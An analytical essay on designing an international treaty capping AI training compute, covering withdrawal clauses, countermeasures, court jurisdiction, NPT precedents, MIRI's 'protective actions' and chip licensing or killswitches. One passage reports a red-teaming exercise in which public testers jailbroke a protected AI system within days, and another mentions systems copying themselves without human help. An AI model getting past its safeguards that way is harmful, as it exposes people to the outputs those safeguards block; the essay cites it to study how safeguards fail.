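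Finke instead bases the notice period for withdrawal on how quickly an outsider that already had the chips could build a data centre, so that parties can leave the treaty in time to stay ahead of it. The fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale data centre allows twelve months for construction, but one developer finished a frontier data centre in about four, so Finke recommends four months' notice. He notes that this calculation would change if the parties could reliably predict or prevent an outsider's build-up.

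A longer notice period gives the remaining states more protection and the departing state less. With a breakout time of six months, Finke's clause would give the remaining states up to ten months' warning and MIRI's up to eighteen. But under MIRI's clause, a party alarmed by an outsider could not respond with its own training run, because it would have lost its chips by the time its withdrawal took effect. It would have to rely on the coalition to stop the outsider.

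Finke's four-month notice period also depends on a ceiling close to the scale of a current frontier training run. The other two drafts set the ceiling at 10^24 operations, which an outsider could reach without a giant data centre. A thousand H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could do it in about a month, and would cost roughly $31 million at the price Scher and colleagues give. By Finke's reasoning, the notice period would then have to shrink to a few weeks, which would give the remaining parties almost no protection. With a low ceiling, the parties should rely on keeping chips away from outsiders rather than on a quick exit.

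### Whether barring exit would keep states out

*Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) describes a trade-off for negotiators. More states will join an agreement, and they may accept deeper commitments, if they know they can leave should it turn out badly. But once the treaty is in force, easy exit tempts parties to leave, or threaten to, whenever compliance becomes inconvenient. The others then have less reason to invest in a treaty that may not last.

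The MIRI draft illustrates this second effect. It raises the concern that a country might join, build up a chip industry with help from the other parties, and then withdraw. It therefore presumes that parties may sell each other AI chips, which last a few years, but not the equipment for making them. The draft also lets the Executive Council limit chip production so that no party can stockpile for a breakout. If no party could withdraw, they might be able to share more, although cheating would still be a concern.

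Governments regularly leave treaties. Helfer counted roughly 1,500 withdrawals from about 5,400 multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004, or about 25 a year. Some were routine, since a state that ratifies a revised labour convention may automatically leave the old one. Exit clauses are therefore more than a formality, but the count doesn't measure how many of those states would have refused to join without one.

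In *Exit, No Exit* (2010), Koremenos and Nau studied withdrawal clauses in a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. They compared how much notice each treaty requires, and how long a state must wait before giving it, with the problem the treaty was meant to solve. They argue that a relatively long notice period can help when states are tempted to benefit from others' efforts without contributing. Finke calculates that his four-month notice period falls at the 28th percentile of the 86 they analysed, so about seven in ten of those agreements require at least that much notice. In Koremenos's later sample of 234 agreements, 70% had a withdrawal clause. Some treaties without one expire after a fixed term.

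*How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (Peacock, 2020) examines the same idea for environmental treaties, which have struggled to attract and keep enough members. A compute ceiling creates a similar temptation, so Koremenos and Nau's argument supports a period closer to MIRI's twelve months than to Finke's four.

Economic theory gives a different reason to expect shallow commitments. In the model in *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (2018), governments are unsure what domestic policies they will want in the future, and the depth of cooperation affects how likely they are to leave. Because they can leave, it is best in the model to cooperate less deeply from the start. An AI treaty might therefore set a higher ceiling that governments are less likely to abandon. But a ceiling too high to prevent a dangerous system would be of little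 use, however many states accepted it.

An exit clause can attract members or put them off, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a government expects to gain 10 from a treaty that holds, but sees a 20% chance that it will regret joining, in which case it would lose 60 if it could not leave and 10 if it could. Without an exit clause, it expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4 and stays out. With one, it expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 and joins. But the other parties can leave too. If there is a 75% chance that one of them will do so and make the treaty worthless, the expected gain falls from 8 to 2, which equals the expected loss, so the government no longer has a reason to join.

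Past treaties suggest that barring withdrawal need not deter many states from joining. Since the Human Rights Committee declared in 1997 that no party may leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, more than thirty states have joined, including Turkey, Indonesia and Pakistan. But states risk little by joining the Covenant, because they face little punishment if they ignore it.

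NATO's founding treaty is better evidence because it concerns national survival. Twelve states, including the United States, signed it in 1949 even though no member could leave for the first twenty years. However, they were promising to defend one another rather than to give up a technology.

An exit clause may also fail to attract the states that matter most. The landmine convention has one, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined because they wanted to keep their mines. The United States and China might similarly reject an AI ceiling because of what it would stop them from doing, whatever the exit terms.

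This evidence does not establish how many states would stay out of an AI treaty that banned withdrawal. Negotiators may include an exit clause because they expect governments to hesitate to join, so comparing the membership of treaties with and without one can mislead. The samples also omit treaties that failed because negotiators could not agree on exit.

Denying states a right to withdraw can also fail to keep them in a treaty after they have joined. In the late 1940s and early 1950s, the Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization, and Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia left UNESCO, the UN's education and science body. Neither organisation had an exit clause. All returned within a few years, and UNESCO's members then added a right to withdraw. Helfer takes such cases as a sign that denying states this right may not be the best way to promote cooperation.

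Other benefits could compensate states for giving up the right to withdraw. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes trade and a share in AI's benefits as the most promising incentives. Under one proposal it reviews, states certified as meeting safety standards would restrict trade in AI products with states that are not. The MIRI draft similarly restricts access to chips, which parties may buy and run under supervision but outsiders generally may not. A ban on withdrawal would therefore do little more to deter a country that imports its chips from joining, because leaving would already cut off its supply. The United States and China have more freedom to refuse, and Scher and colleagues' plan depends on those two agreeing first.

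Finke would leave out the exit clause if no state outside the treaty had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. He points to the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the controversy over withdrawals from the Anti-Ballistic Missile and Non-Proliferation treaties. The naval treaty is a useful precedent, but his account of how it ended is unreliable. The five powers signed it in February 1922 and Japan gave notice in December 1934, but Finke puts Japan's notice at the end of a 24-year period.

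Under Article XXIII of the naval treaty, no power could end the treaty before 31 December 1936, but any one power could end it for all five by giving two years' notice. Japan did so at the first opportunity. A separate article let a power suspend most of its obligations during a war that affected its naval defence. The treaty shows that rival powers will accept a limit they cannot leave for almost fifteen years if it covers all the leading powers and has an end date, but it is not evidence that they would accept a permanent limit.

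The five states with large data centres could agree that an AI treaty comes into force only when all five have ratified it. Miotti's draft would come into force after two ratifications, so its first members might be bound while their main rivals were not, and they would have good reason to insist on an exit clause. But a strict entry condition can block a treaty for decades. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named states and has still not come into force.

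### When a limit becomes obsolete or unnecessary

A government might also refuse a permanent ceiling because it expects that either better training methods will make the ceiling obsolete or progress in controlling advanced AI will make it unnecessary.

Finke would solve the second problem with a relaxation condition, which raises the ceiling when the parties meet an agreed test. He thinks the test should, in order of importance, track the real danger, leave governments enough freedom to change their minds, allow clear verification, and have worked in earlier treaties. His ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. He rates several possible conditions against these criteria.

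| Condition for raising the ceiling | Tracks the real danger | Easy to verify | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Developers can prepare for the day the limit ends |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Weaker systems reveal little about stronger ones |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | States may never agree to create it |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Experts and governments may disagree on what is enough |

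The high mark for verifying incidents seems generous. Finke himself notes that people may disagree about whether an AI system, its user or its maker caused the harm, and warns that someone who wanted to keep the ceiling could stage incidents.

Progress in safety looks like the best basis for a condition, but it is hard to turn into a test. The parties could appoint a council of experts to estimate the chance of a catastrophe over, say, 25 years with and without the ceiling, but a government that disagreed with the estimate would feel that outsiders were deciding its policy. Or the parties could list technical problems for researchers to solve, such as proving mathematically that a system will not produce harmful output, but many developers regard such proofs as impractical.

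A safeguard can also pass a practical test before it is reliable. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system give harmful answers. None got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. If the first result had been the treaty's condition, the parties would have raised the ceiling because of a safeguard that did not hold. A condition should therefore require repeated tests by people who gain from finding failures, and let the parties lower the ceiling again if a safeguard breaks.

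Nobody yet knows what the right test is, so Finke would limit training first and have the new organisation work out the conditions during the five years. He takes the idea from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, in which states promised research and cooperation two years before they agreed on binding cuts in the Montreal Protocol. AI moves too fast to wait for the research, so he would put the restrictions in place at the start.

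Relaxation conditions can only raise a ceiling, so they do not help when it has become too high. The other drafts do more to address this problem. Under Miotti's draft, the parties would meet at least once a year to review the thresholds, which they are expected to lower over time. In the MIRI draft, a technical body can change definitions and methods quickly, subject to the Executive Council's veto. The Council can also amend the treaty for every party without their votes. A state without a seat on the Council could therefore face much stricter limits than it had accepted, which would give it a good reason to demand a right to leave.

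Finke also mentions restrictions based on what a system can do, such as copying itself without human help. These might never need relaxing, because they would target the danger directly. They would suit a permanent core duty if the parties could agree on how to test for such abilities. The compute ceiling could then have a fixed term, and no party could leave it before the term ends.

Governments would still have to decide what happens to the ceiling if they disagree at the end of the term. Requiring unanimity would let a single state decide for the rest, either the one most eager to race (if the ceiling lapses by default) or the most cautious one (if it continues by default). The Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided this by letting a majority of its parties decide, 25 years after it took effect in 1970, whether to extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely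 without a vote.

The five governments could use the same method with a five-year term and a majority of four. Each would join knowing that it could be outvoted and remain bound. A government that could not accept this would probably ask for an exit clause, and the others would have to decide whether its membership was worth the risk of its leaving.

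## Enforcement against a state that leaves or breaks the treaty

The parties to a trade treaty can largely enforce it themselves by retaliating. If one country raises a tariff it promised to keep low, its partner raises one too, which gives the first country a reason to back down. Retaliation in kind works badly for a duty meant to keep everyone safe. If one of the five states started a project that might produce a system nobody can control, the other four would mainly endanger themselves by starting similar projects in response.

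The International Law Commission (2001) recognised the same problem with human rights in its commentary on state responsibility. It thought that violating such rights in reply to a violation was most unlikely to make the first state comply. It added that if states could reply only in kind, a state would benefit from committing outrages that the injured state was not prepared to copy. It also noted that no state may suspend a duty as a countermeasure if the treaty forbids suspending that duty under any circumstances. An unconditional ban on uncontrollable AI would therefore rule out the usual response to a breach of an arms treaty, and the four would have to put pressure on the violator in other ways.

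### Pressure outside the treaty

A state may always respond with unfriendly but lawful acts, which lawyers call retorsion. It can end voluntary aid, refuse visas, recall its ambassador or stop selling chips that no agreement obliges it to sell. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that the law permits in response to another state's breach, to make that state comply. It need not concern the same subject as the breach, so the four could respond to a prohibited training run by suspending the violator's landing rights or its protection under an investment treaty.

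The Commission attached several conditions to countermeasures. A state taking them must first demand that the other state comply and offer to negotiate. The measures must be proportionate, must be reversible as far as possible and must not involve force. They must end once the other state has complied and made reparation. The state taking them also acts at its own risk. If the four suspended a trade agreement over a training run that turned out to be below the ceiling, they would themselves be in breach, so they would want a finding from the inspectorate before acting.

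A ban on withdrawal would have its clearest legal effect on countermeasures, because these require a prior wrongful act. If the treaty allows exit and a state leaves properly before training a model above the treaty's ceiling, it has broken no treaty duty, and the other states are normally limited to retorsion. If the treaty bars exit, or the ceiling still binds states after they leave, the same training run is a breach, and the other states may suspend their own obligations to that state. They may need to do so because trade, aviation and investment treaties restrict much of what governments would want to do in response. For example, a full embargo on a fellow member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) breaks trade rules unless an exception, such as the one for national security, covers it.

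### Which states may act

The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) allow an injured state to take countermeasures. Under Article 42, when a state breaches a duty it owes to a whole group, another member counts as injured if the breach specially affects it or radically changes the position of all the other members with respect to further performance of the duty. Article 48 allows states that are not injured to demand that a breach of a collective duty stop, but Article 54 leaves open whether they may also take countermeasures.

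An ordinary compute ceiling resembles a disarmament duty, so a serious breach probably injures all the other parties, including the sixth party with no large data centres. But an unconditional core duty binds each party whatever the others do, so a breach does not change anyone's position with respect to further performance. A party that cannot show special harm may then have only its Article 48 rights. Some parties could therefore have less power to respond to a breach of the core duty than to a breach of the ceiling, even though the core duty has the most at stake.

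The Commission's draft of 2000 was broader and would have let any state take countermeasures against serious breaches of duties owed to the international community. China wanted the provision deleted because it thought only the injured state could take countermeasures and feared the provision could become a pretext for power politics. Britain proposed a clause that left the question open, and the United States supported it. The final text preserves a right to take "lawful measures" without defining them.

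Before 2001, there were few examples of states taking countermeasures in the collective interest, and most involved Western states. The commentary gives the example of European governments that banned Yugoslav flights in 1998 over the crisis in Kosovo, although several had aviation agreements with Yugoslavia. Britain first planned to give the twelve months' notice its agreement required. It then stopped the flights at once, arguing that the Yugoslav government had forfeited its right to the notice because of President Slobodan Milošević's human rights record. In two other cases, European governments suspended treaties by claiming that circumstances had changed instead. The Commission concluded that states had no clearly recognised right to take such countermeasures.

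The largest later example is the freezing of Russian Central Bank assets after Russia invaded Ukraine. Within four days, seven states that held the assets had frozen them, including the United States, Germany and Japan. Kamminga (2023) argues that the freeze is permissible as a countermeasure by third parties to stop serious aggression. He does not think confiscation would qualify as a countermeasure, though it might be lawful as a way to repair the damage. He also cites American control of the Afghan central bank's assets as a reason for safeguards against abuse. Western governments have been cautious too. In 2024 the G7 agreed to lend Ukraine about $50 billion and repay the loan from the profits on the assets, without confiscating the assets themselves.

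More governments now claim such a right. Estonia claimed it for cyber operations in 2019, Poland claimed it in more general terms in 2023, and the Netherlands accepted it for serious breaches in 2024. France and Canada have rejected it, at least for cyber operations, and China says that states disagree. Just Security's *Transferring Russian Assets to Compensate Ukraine* describes the question as still "vexed". Governments that impose sanctions rarely state their legal grounds, so it is hard to tell whether they believe they are using this right or only taking unfriendly steps that are lawful without it.

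The five should address this in the treaty rather than leave it to custom. They could agree that a breach of the core duty injures every party, and list the other agreements that any party may then suspend towards the violator. Between the parties, such a clause would settle the question whatever the general law turned out to be. But a small country that suspended trade with the United States or China would still hurt itself far more than its target, and either can retaliate. In 2025, for instance, China responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many electronics makers need.

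### Which court could hear the case

The ICJ can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, whether in general, in a particular treaty, or for the case at hand. Neither the United States nor China accepts it in general.

The United States used to accept the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), on terms that required six months' notice to end its acceptance. On 6 April 1984, three days before Nicaragua sued over American support for armed rebels, the United States announced that disputes over Central America were excluded with immediate effect. The ICJ held that the United States was bound by its own notice period, and ruled against it in 1986. By then the United States had stopped taking part in the case and had ended its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction, this time with the required notice. The notice period allowed the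 case to proceed but did not produce compliance. The United States later vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for full compliance with the judgment.

The People's Republic of China has never accepted the ICJ's general jurisdiction and has never been a party to a contested case there. It usually opts out of treaty clauses that send disputes to the court, including the Genocide Convention clause that The Gambia used to bring its case against Myanmar. The United States accepts that clause only for cases in which it gives specific consent. In 2013, the Philippines began arbitration against China over the South China Sea under a treaty that makes such proceedings compulsory. China refused to take part and later declared the award void. It prefers mediation, and in 2025 it led the creation of an international mediation body in Hong Kong.

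Both countries did accept compulsory dispute settlement at the WTO, because they wanted the trade that came with membership. An AI treaty that gave access to chips or to the products of safe systems might create a similar incentive. But the United States later blocked the appointment of judges to the WTO's appeal body, which has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019. An AI tribunal would need judges who keep serving until their successors take office, so that no party could disable it by refusing to fill vacancies. The treaty should also prohibit reservations to the tribunal's jurisdiction.

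### When a permanent member is the violator

The UN Security Council's permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto enforcement measures against themselves. Under the UN Charter, a party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but it may vote on sanctions or force.

In February 2022 Russia vetoed a UN Security Council resolution deploring its invasion of Ukraine. The Council then referred the question to the General Assembly by a procedural vote, which cannot be vetoed, and 141 states supported a resolution there. The Assembly can recommend measures but cannot order them, and only a minority of states imposed sanctions. If an American or Chinese developer broke an AI treaty with its government's support, the Assembly could probably do no more than identify the violator and give political cover to states that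 wanted to act.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran offers a better model. Under the Security Council resolution that endorsed it, any participant could report serious non-performance, and UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so the veto protected the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. The United States had tried to use it in 2020, but most Council members would not accept its notice because it had left the agreement two years earlier.

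An AI treaty could use the same device. On the day the treaty came into force, the Council would adopt a resolution listing sanctions. These would take effect when the inspectorate reported a prohibited training run and last until the Council ended them. The United States and China would have to let the resolution pass at a time when neither expected to be the target. Even then, a permanent member could later refuse to recognise that the sanctions had taken effect, as Russia and China did with the sanctions on Iran.

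### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

North Korea is the only state that has announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which all but five of the parties give up nuclear weapons. It joined in 1985 but did not admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) until 1992. The samples they took suggested that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. In February 1993 the agency, which had also received intelligence from member states, demanded access to two undeclared sites.

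North Korea gave notice of withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 12 March 1993. It cited joint military exercises by the United States and South Korea and accused the inspectors of bias. The United States, Britain and Russia, which hold the treaty's official copies, questioned whether these were extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject. In May the Security Council, with China and Pakistan abstaining, called on North Korea to reconsider but imposed no penalty. After talks with American officials in New York, North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June for "as long as it considers necessary".

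North Korea then claimed a special status, neither fully inside the treaty nor outside it. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, it froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The agreement broke down in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and the oil deliveries stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, because it counted the notice it had given in 1993 towards the required period.

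If North Korea's 1993 suspension cancelled its first notice of withdrawal, a new three-month notice period began in January 2003 and ended in April. If its reasons for withdrawing were inadequate, it may never have left the treaty. The other parties avoided taking a position on whether it was still a member. At their meeting that spring, the chairman kept North Korea's nameplate himself so that nobody had to decide whether to put it on the table. The IAEA had referred the case to the Security Council in February, but the Council took no action.

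North Korea tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006, three years and nine months after announcing its withdrawal. The Council imposed sanctions only after the test, in Resolution 1718. The resolution banned trade in heavy weapons, missile technology and luxury goods, froze assets linked to the weapons programmes, and demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal. The UN Charter made the resolution binding, so the Council did not have to settle whether North Korea was still a party to the treaty.

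Later resolutions cut off most of North Korea's exports and much of its oil, but did not make it give up its weapons. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that North Korea had about fifty warheads. Scher and colleagues concede that the consequences were not enough to stop it.

Enforcement would be harder with AI than in this case. The Council had almost four years to act between the announcement and the test, whereas a state with enough chips might need only months to complete a training run. The end of that run would also produce no seismic signal like the one that lets stations around the world detect a nuclear test.

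### Iran's threats to leave

Iran is still a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its parliament has discussed leaving throughout 2026. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked Iran again in 2026. On 28 March, the member of parliament Malek Shariati said an urgent withdrawal bill had been submitted, although parliament had not met since the new strikes began, according to Iran International's *Bill to quit NPT, overhaul nuclear policy submitted in Iran* (2026). The bill would also repeal the law that implemented the 2015 agreement and support a new pact on peaceful nuclear technology with friendly countries.

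Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* reports that Shariati relied on the NPT's supreme-interests clause. A spokesman for the parliament's national security committee called continued membership "meaningless" because it had not protected Iran from attack. Iran can more plausibly cite extraordinary events than North Korea could in 1993, since the bombing of inspected nuclear sites plainly relates to the treaty's subject. Business Today's *Iran moves to fast track exit from Nuclear Non Proliferation Treaty* explains that once the notice period ended, Iran would no longer be subject to the treaty's limits or to routine inspections.

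In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for failing to meet its inspection duties. Al-Ahed News' *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal*, from an outlet close to the Lebanese movement Hezbollah, puts the vote at 23 in favour, with Russia, China and Niger against. Iranian lawmakers then submitted another urgent bill to withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said that Iran still did not intend to build a weapon but might leave the treaty in response to threats.

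Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports that members of Iran's parliament were debating withdrawal from the NPT in mid-November. According to Vesti, a Bulgarian news site citing Russian and Iranian agencies, the country's leaders had evidently not decided by 23 November, when Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the national security committee, said that parliament would pass a law as soon as they decided to leave.

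Iran can use its right to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a threat even if it never leaves. A ban on withdrawal would weaken that threat, but it would not bring inspectors back to sites a government had closed. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the 2025 strikes without leaving the treaty.

Other governments may also compare the two countries. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, built nuclear weapons and has not been attacked, while Iran stayed in, has no known weapon and has been bombed repeatedly. The obvious lesson is to finish a forbidden project quickly and in secret before announcing anything, which is the opposite of what the parties to an AI treaty would want to encourage.

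### Protective actions in the MIRI draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft goes well beyond sanctions. Under Article XII, any party may take "protective actions" if it has credible evidence that a state is developing, or is about to develop, a superintelligence in violation of the treaty's limits. These actions include sabotaging the project through cyber operations, seizing chips and destroying data centres by military force. A party may take them against other parties, former parties and states that never joined.

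Under Article XII, protective actions are a last resort. Except in emergencies, a party must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. It must keep its action necessary and proportionate, limit harm to civilians, and publicly state its target and the conditions for stopping. It may not annex territory or seek to change the government. The other parties promise not to retaliate or treat the action as aggression, and the treaty's Executive Council reviews it afterwards.

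Scher and colleagues argue that states would act this way whatever the treaty said, and that saying so openly makes deterrence clearer and abuse less likely. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which produced the draft, adds in a LessWrong post that one reckless outsider could undo everyone else's restraint. It expects outsiders to have too few chips to do so, because a coalition that included the United States, China and their allies would control almost all advanced chip production. Force would be reserved for the rare project that slipped through.

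This scheme is hardest to apply to states that never joined. Under Articles 34 and 35 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no duty for an outside state unless that state expressly accepts it in writing. An outsider that trains a model with 10^25 operations therefore does not violate the draft's ceiling. It may breach the customary duty to prevent serious harm abroad, but that duty sets no limit on operations. The parties' promise not to retaliate does not bind the outsider or its allies either.

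A former party is in a different position because it accepted, when it joined, that a state which leaves "remains subject to Protective Actions". But the draft also calls such a state a non-party, and does not expressly say that the ban on superintelligence still binds that state. Adding the sentence "Articles I and XII continue to bind a State after its withdrawal" could fix this. The remaining parties could then treat a forbidden project as a breach and respond with the agreed countermeasures.

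No such sentence would make the use of force lawful. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another, and Article 103 gives the Charter priority over any other treaty. The two recognised exceptions are authorisation by the Security Council and self-defence under Article 51 "if an armed attack occurs". Article XII relies on self-defence, which it claims may need to be pre-emptive.

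Supporters could say that waiting for an attack makes no sense if the first one would kill everyone. Some governments already accept self-defence against an imminent attack, and a few judge imminence by whether a later response would come too late. On that view, the last chance to act might be while the model is still in training. But a state that builds a dangerous system usually does not intend to attack anyone. Other states would be defending themselves against an accident whose probability experts dispute. If each government could judge the risk for itself, a state could bomb a rival's data centre for commercial or military reasons and claim self-defence.

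Past practice gives Article XII less support than the draft suggests. The draft's notes cite Resolution 1718, the sabotage of Iranian centrifuges with the Stuxnet computer worm, the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the 2025 strikes on Iran. The resolution was a decision of the Security Council, not an action by individual parties. The other cases show that states have used sabotage and force, but do not establish that they had a right to do so. When Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor that was under IAEA inspection in 1981, the Council unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter.

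Parties might try to solve the problem by consenting to force in advance. A state can invite foreign troops onto its territory, but lawyers disagree about whether it can use a treaty to give others permanent permission to use force against it, even if it later objects. Under the 1960 Treaty of Guarantee, Britain, Greece and Turkey each reserved the right to act alone to restore Cyprus's constitutional order. Turkey relied on this right when it invaded in 1974 after a coup, and its troops are still there. Article XII forbids permanent occupation, but the Treaty of Guarantee had a limit too, since it permitted action only to restore the previous order.

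The position differs by measure and target:

| Measure | Party in breach | Former party | State that never joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing visas, aid or chips nobody has promised | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| Suspending trade or aviation agreements | Lawful as a countermeasure | Lawful if a treaty duty outlasts exit | Disputed, and only for a breach of general international law |
| Destroying a data centre | Unlawful without Council authorisation or a valid claim of self-defence | The same | The same |

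The draft's two founding powers, the United States and China, have nuclear weapons, so nobody could safely bomb their data centres. Article XII could deter a small state that had smuggled in chips, but it could do little against these two, whose withdrawal would matter most.

The institutions in the draft have a similar weakness. Because the Executive Council needs consensus to order a surprise inspection, the United States or China could block an inspection of one of its own sites. The other version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a council of fifteen that approves inspections by majority vote. The five permanent members of the Security Council would have seats but no veto. This arrangement is better for enforcement, though the United States and China may find it harder to accept. *A Tentative Draft* says that its writers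 are not well versed in international law and that the text is an illustration.

A legally safer Article XII would spell out economic measures in detail and leave the use of force to the UN Charter's rules. This would deter potential violators less, but more governments could sign the treaty.

### Reaching companies and researchers

Oscar Pearce, a researcher at the Australian National University, argues in Opinio Juris that arms control models are incomplete because an AI treaty would mainly have to restrain private companies. He is interested in the ICC because it enforces international duties against people rather than states.

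He would borrow two features of the ICC. One is complementarity, under which the court takes a case only when national authorities are unwilling or unable to deal with it properly. An AI body could likewise leave a company to its home government and step in only if that government failed to act. The other is the Rome Statute's requirement that states cooperate with the court, for instance by arresting suspects and handing over evidence. Similar duties would help an AI body if an illegal project had its data centre in one country, its engineers in another and its headquarters in a third.

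Pearce is particularly worried that a company could do forbidden work where the rules are lax and sell the results elsewhere. He thinks it unreasonable to expect each country to review a developer's work in every other country, so he wants some international oversight with penalties. But he notes that the ICC tries only individuals, that the crimes it covers are far more heinous than training too large a model, and that governments are unlikely to put AI development under an international criminal court.

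Enforcing an AI treaty through the International Criminal Court (ICC) would be very difficult. The United States and China have not joined the court, and in 2025 the United States sanctioned its prosecutor and several of its judges. New crimes also take a long time to add. The ICC's members agreed on a definition of aggression in 2010, but the court could not try anyone for it until 2018. The annotations to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggest extending crimes against humanity to cover researchers who deliberately try to build a superintelligence. A prosecutor would have to prove what the researchers intended, and most of them would say they meant to build something safe.

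Complementarity is also best suited to cases where a company has defied its government. If the government ordered or licensed the project, it would be unwilling to prosecute, so an international body could take the case. But that government would control the suspects, the evidence and the data centre.

Other countries can penalise such a company if it sells in their markets. The European Union's AI Act allows fines for prohibited practices of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with €50 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €3.5 billion. Parties to an AI treaty could agree to exclude from their markets any model trained in breach of the ceiling, wherever it was trained, and to accept the inspectorate's findings as evidence. This would largely close Pearce's loophole without a new court. It would deter a company that wanted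 customers abroad, but not a military laboratory.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team wants people who do forbidden research to risk arrest even if they move to a country outside the treaty. Each party could make it a crime for its own citizens to work on such projects anywhere, as many countries already do for chemical weapons. A researcher who never returned would be safe from prosecution, but would have to avoid most of the world's research centres.

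### Courts and construction schedules

Even a court with jurisdiction over every state would usually be too slow. The Gambia waited seven years for its judgment against Myanmar, and Belgium waited almost three and a half for one against Senegal. Finke puts the fastest construction of a frontier data centre at about four months, and a state that already has one needs only enough time for the training run.

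| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| ICJ judgment, The Gambia v. Myanmar | 7 years |
| ICJ judgment, Nicaragua v. United States | 2 years and 2 months |
| Three-month wait before leaving or suspending under the Vienna Convention | 3 months |
| Fastest construction of a frontier data centre | About 4 months |
| ICJ interim order, Ukraine v. Russia (2022) | 18 days |
| First Security Council sanctions after North Korea's 2006 test | 5 days |
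| Freeze of Russian Central Bank assets | 4 days |

Courts can act faster by issuing interim orders, which protect a party's rights until judgment. In March 1999 Germany asked the ICJ to stop Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand, a German citizen who had not been told of his right to contact his consulate. The ICJ ordered a stay the next day, but Arizona executed him that evening. In 2001 the court confirmed that such orders are binding. In 2022 it ordered Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine, and Russia refused. An interim order could therefore come in time to stop a training run, but it would work only if the government was willing to obey it.

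Such an order could also force other states to suspend their countermeasures, because the Commission's rules require this once the breach has stopped and the dispute is before a court that can make binding decisions. The violator could exploit this rule by pausing its training run and accepting a long court case, so that its trade is restored while it keeps the half-trained model. The treaty should therefore provide that a breach continues until inspectors have secured or deleted the model.

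The MIRI draft sets a much shorter timetable. A state suspected of a breach must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Once the Executive Council approves a surprise inspection, the state must open the site within 24 hours. Scher and colleagues hope this is fast enough that parties will wait for a ruling before acting alone. The timetable's weakness is that the inspection article sets no deadline for the Council's decision.

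The five could remove that delay by reversing the default, as the Iran resolution did. A state that refused access for more than 24 hours would automatically lose chip deliveries and its listed trade benefits, unless four of the five voted within a week to restore them. A tribunal could later decide whether the inspectors had been right and order compensation if they had not. A mistaken suspension of trade would be expensive, but easier to reverse than a finished training run.

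## Technical arrangements that make leaving futile

Sanctions and court orders help only if the other states can act before a prohibited training run ends. The parties could instead arrange their hardware in advance so that a state that left would have little hardware to train on. This would lengthen that state's breakout time whether or not the treaty bars withdrawal.

The most drastic method would be to dismantle AI chips and the industry that makes them. Scher and colleagues think a country might then take a decade or more to build what it needed, giving the others plenty of time to intervene. They preferred to let chips keep running under supervision, because people benefit from using them. But the notes to their draft include several less drastic obstacles that worried parties could add.

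### Chips that need other states' permission

Under a shared licensing scheme, manufacturers would build a lock into every new AI chip. The chip would run only with a digital licence, which several governments would have to approve and which would expire after, say, three months. If a state left the treaty, the others could stop approving its licences, and its chips would stop working when their current licences expired. The state would keep the disabled chips, any older chips without locks, and copies of its trained models.

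The number of signatures a licence needs determines who can keep chips running and who can stop them. Aarne and Petrie suggest that one signature from any of several major states could be enough, so that no state's chips would stop unless all of those major states refused to sign. This would make abuse less likely, but a major state that left could go on licensing its own chips. If all five states in the example had to sign, any one of them could shut down the other four's chips. If three of the five had to sign, a departing state would need two others to help it, and a loyal state would lose its chips only if three refused to sign.

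Scher and colleagues also mention mutual killswitches, which would let American and Chinese officials permanently shut off each other's large chip clusters. Unlike a licence, which lapses if the other states do nothing, a killswitch works only if someone sends a command and the command gets through. A killswitch is also more dangerous in a crisis, because a government that expected to lose its data centres might shut off its rival's first.

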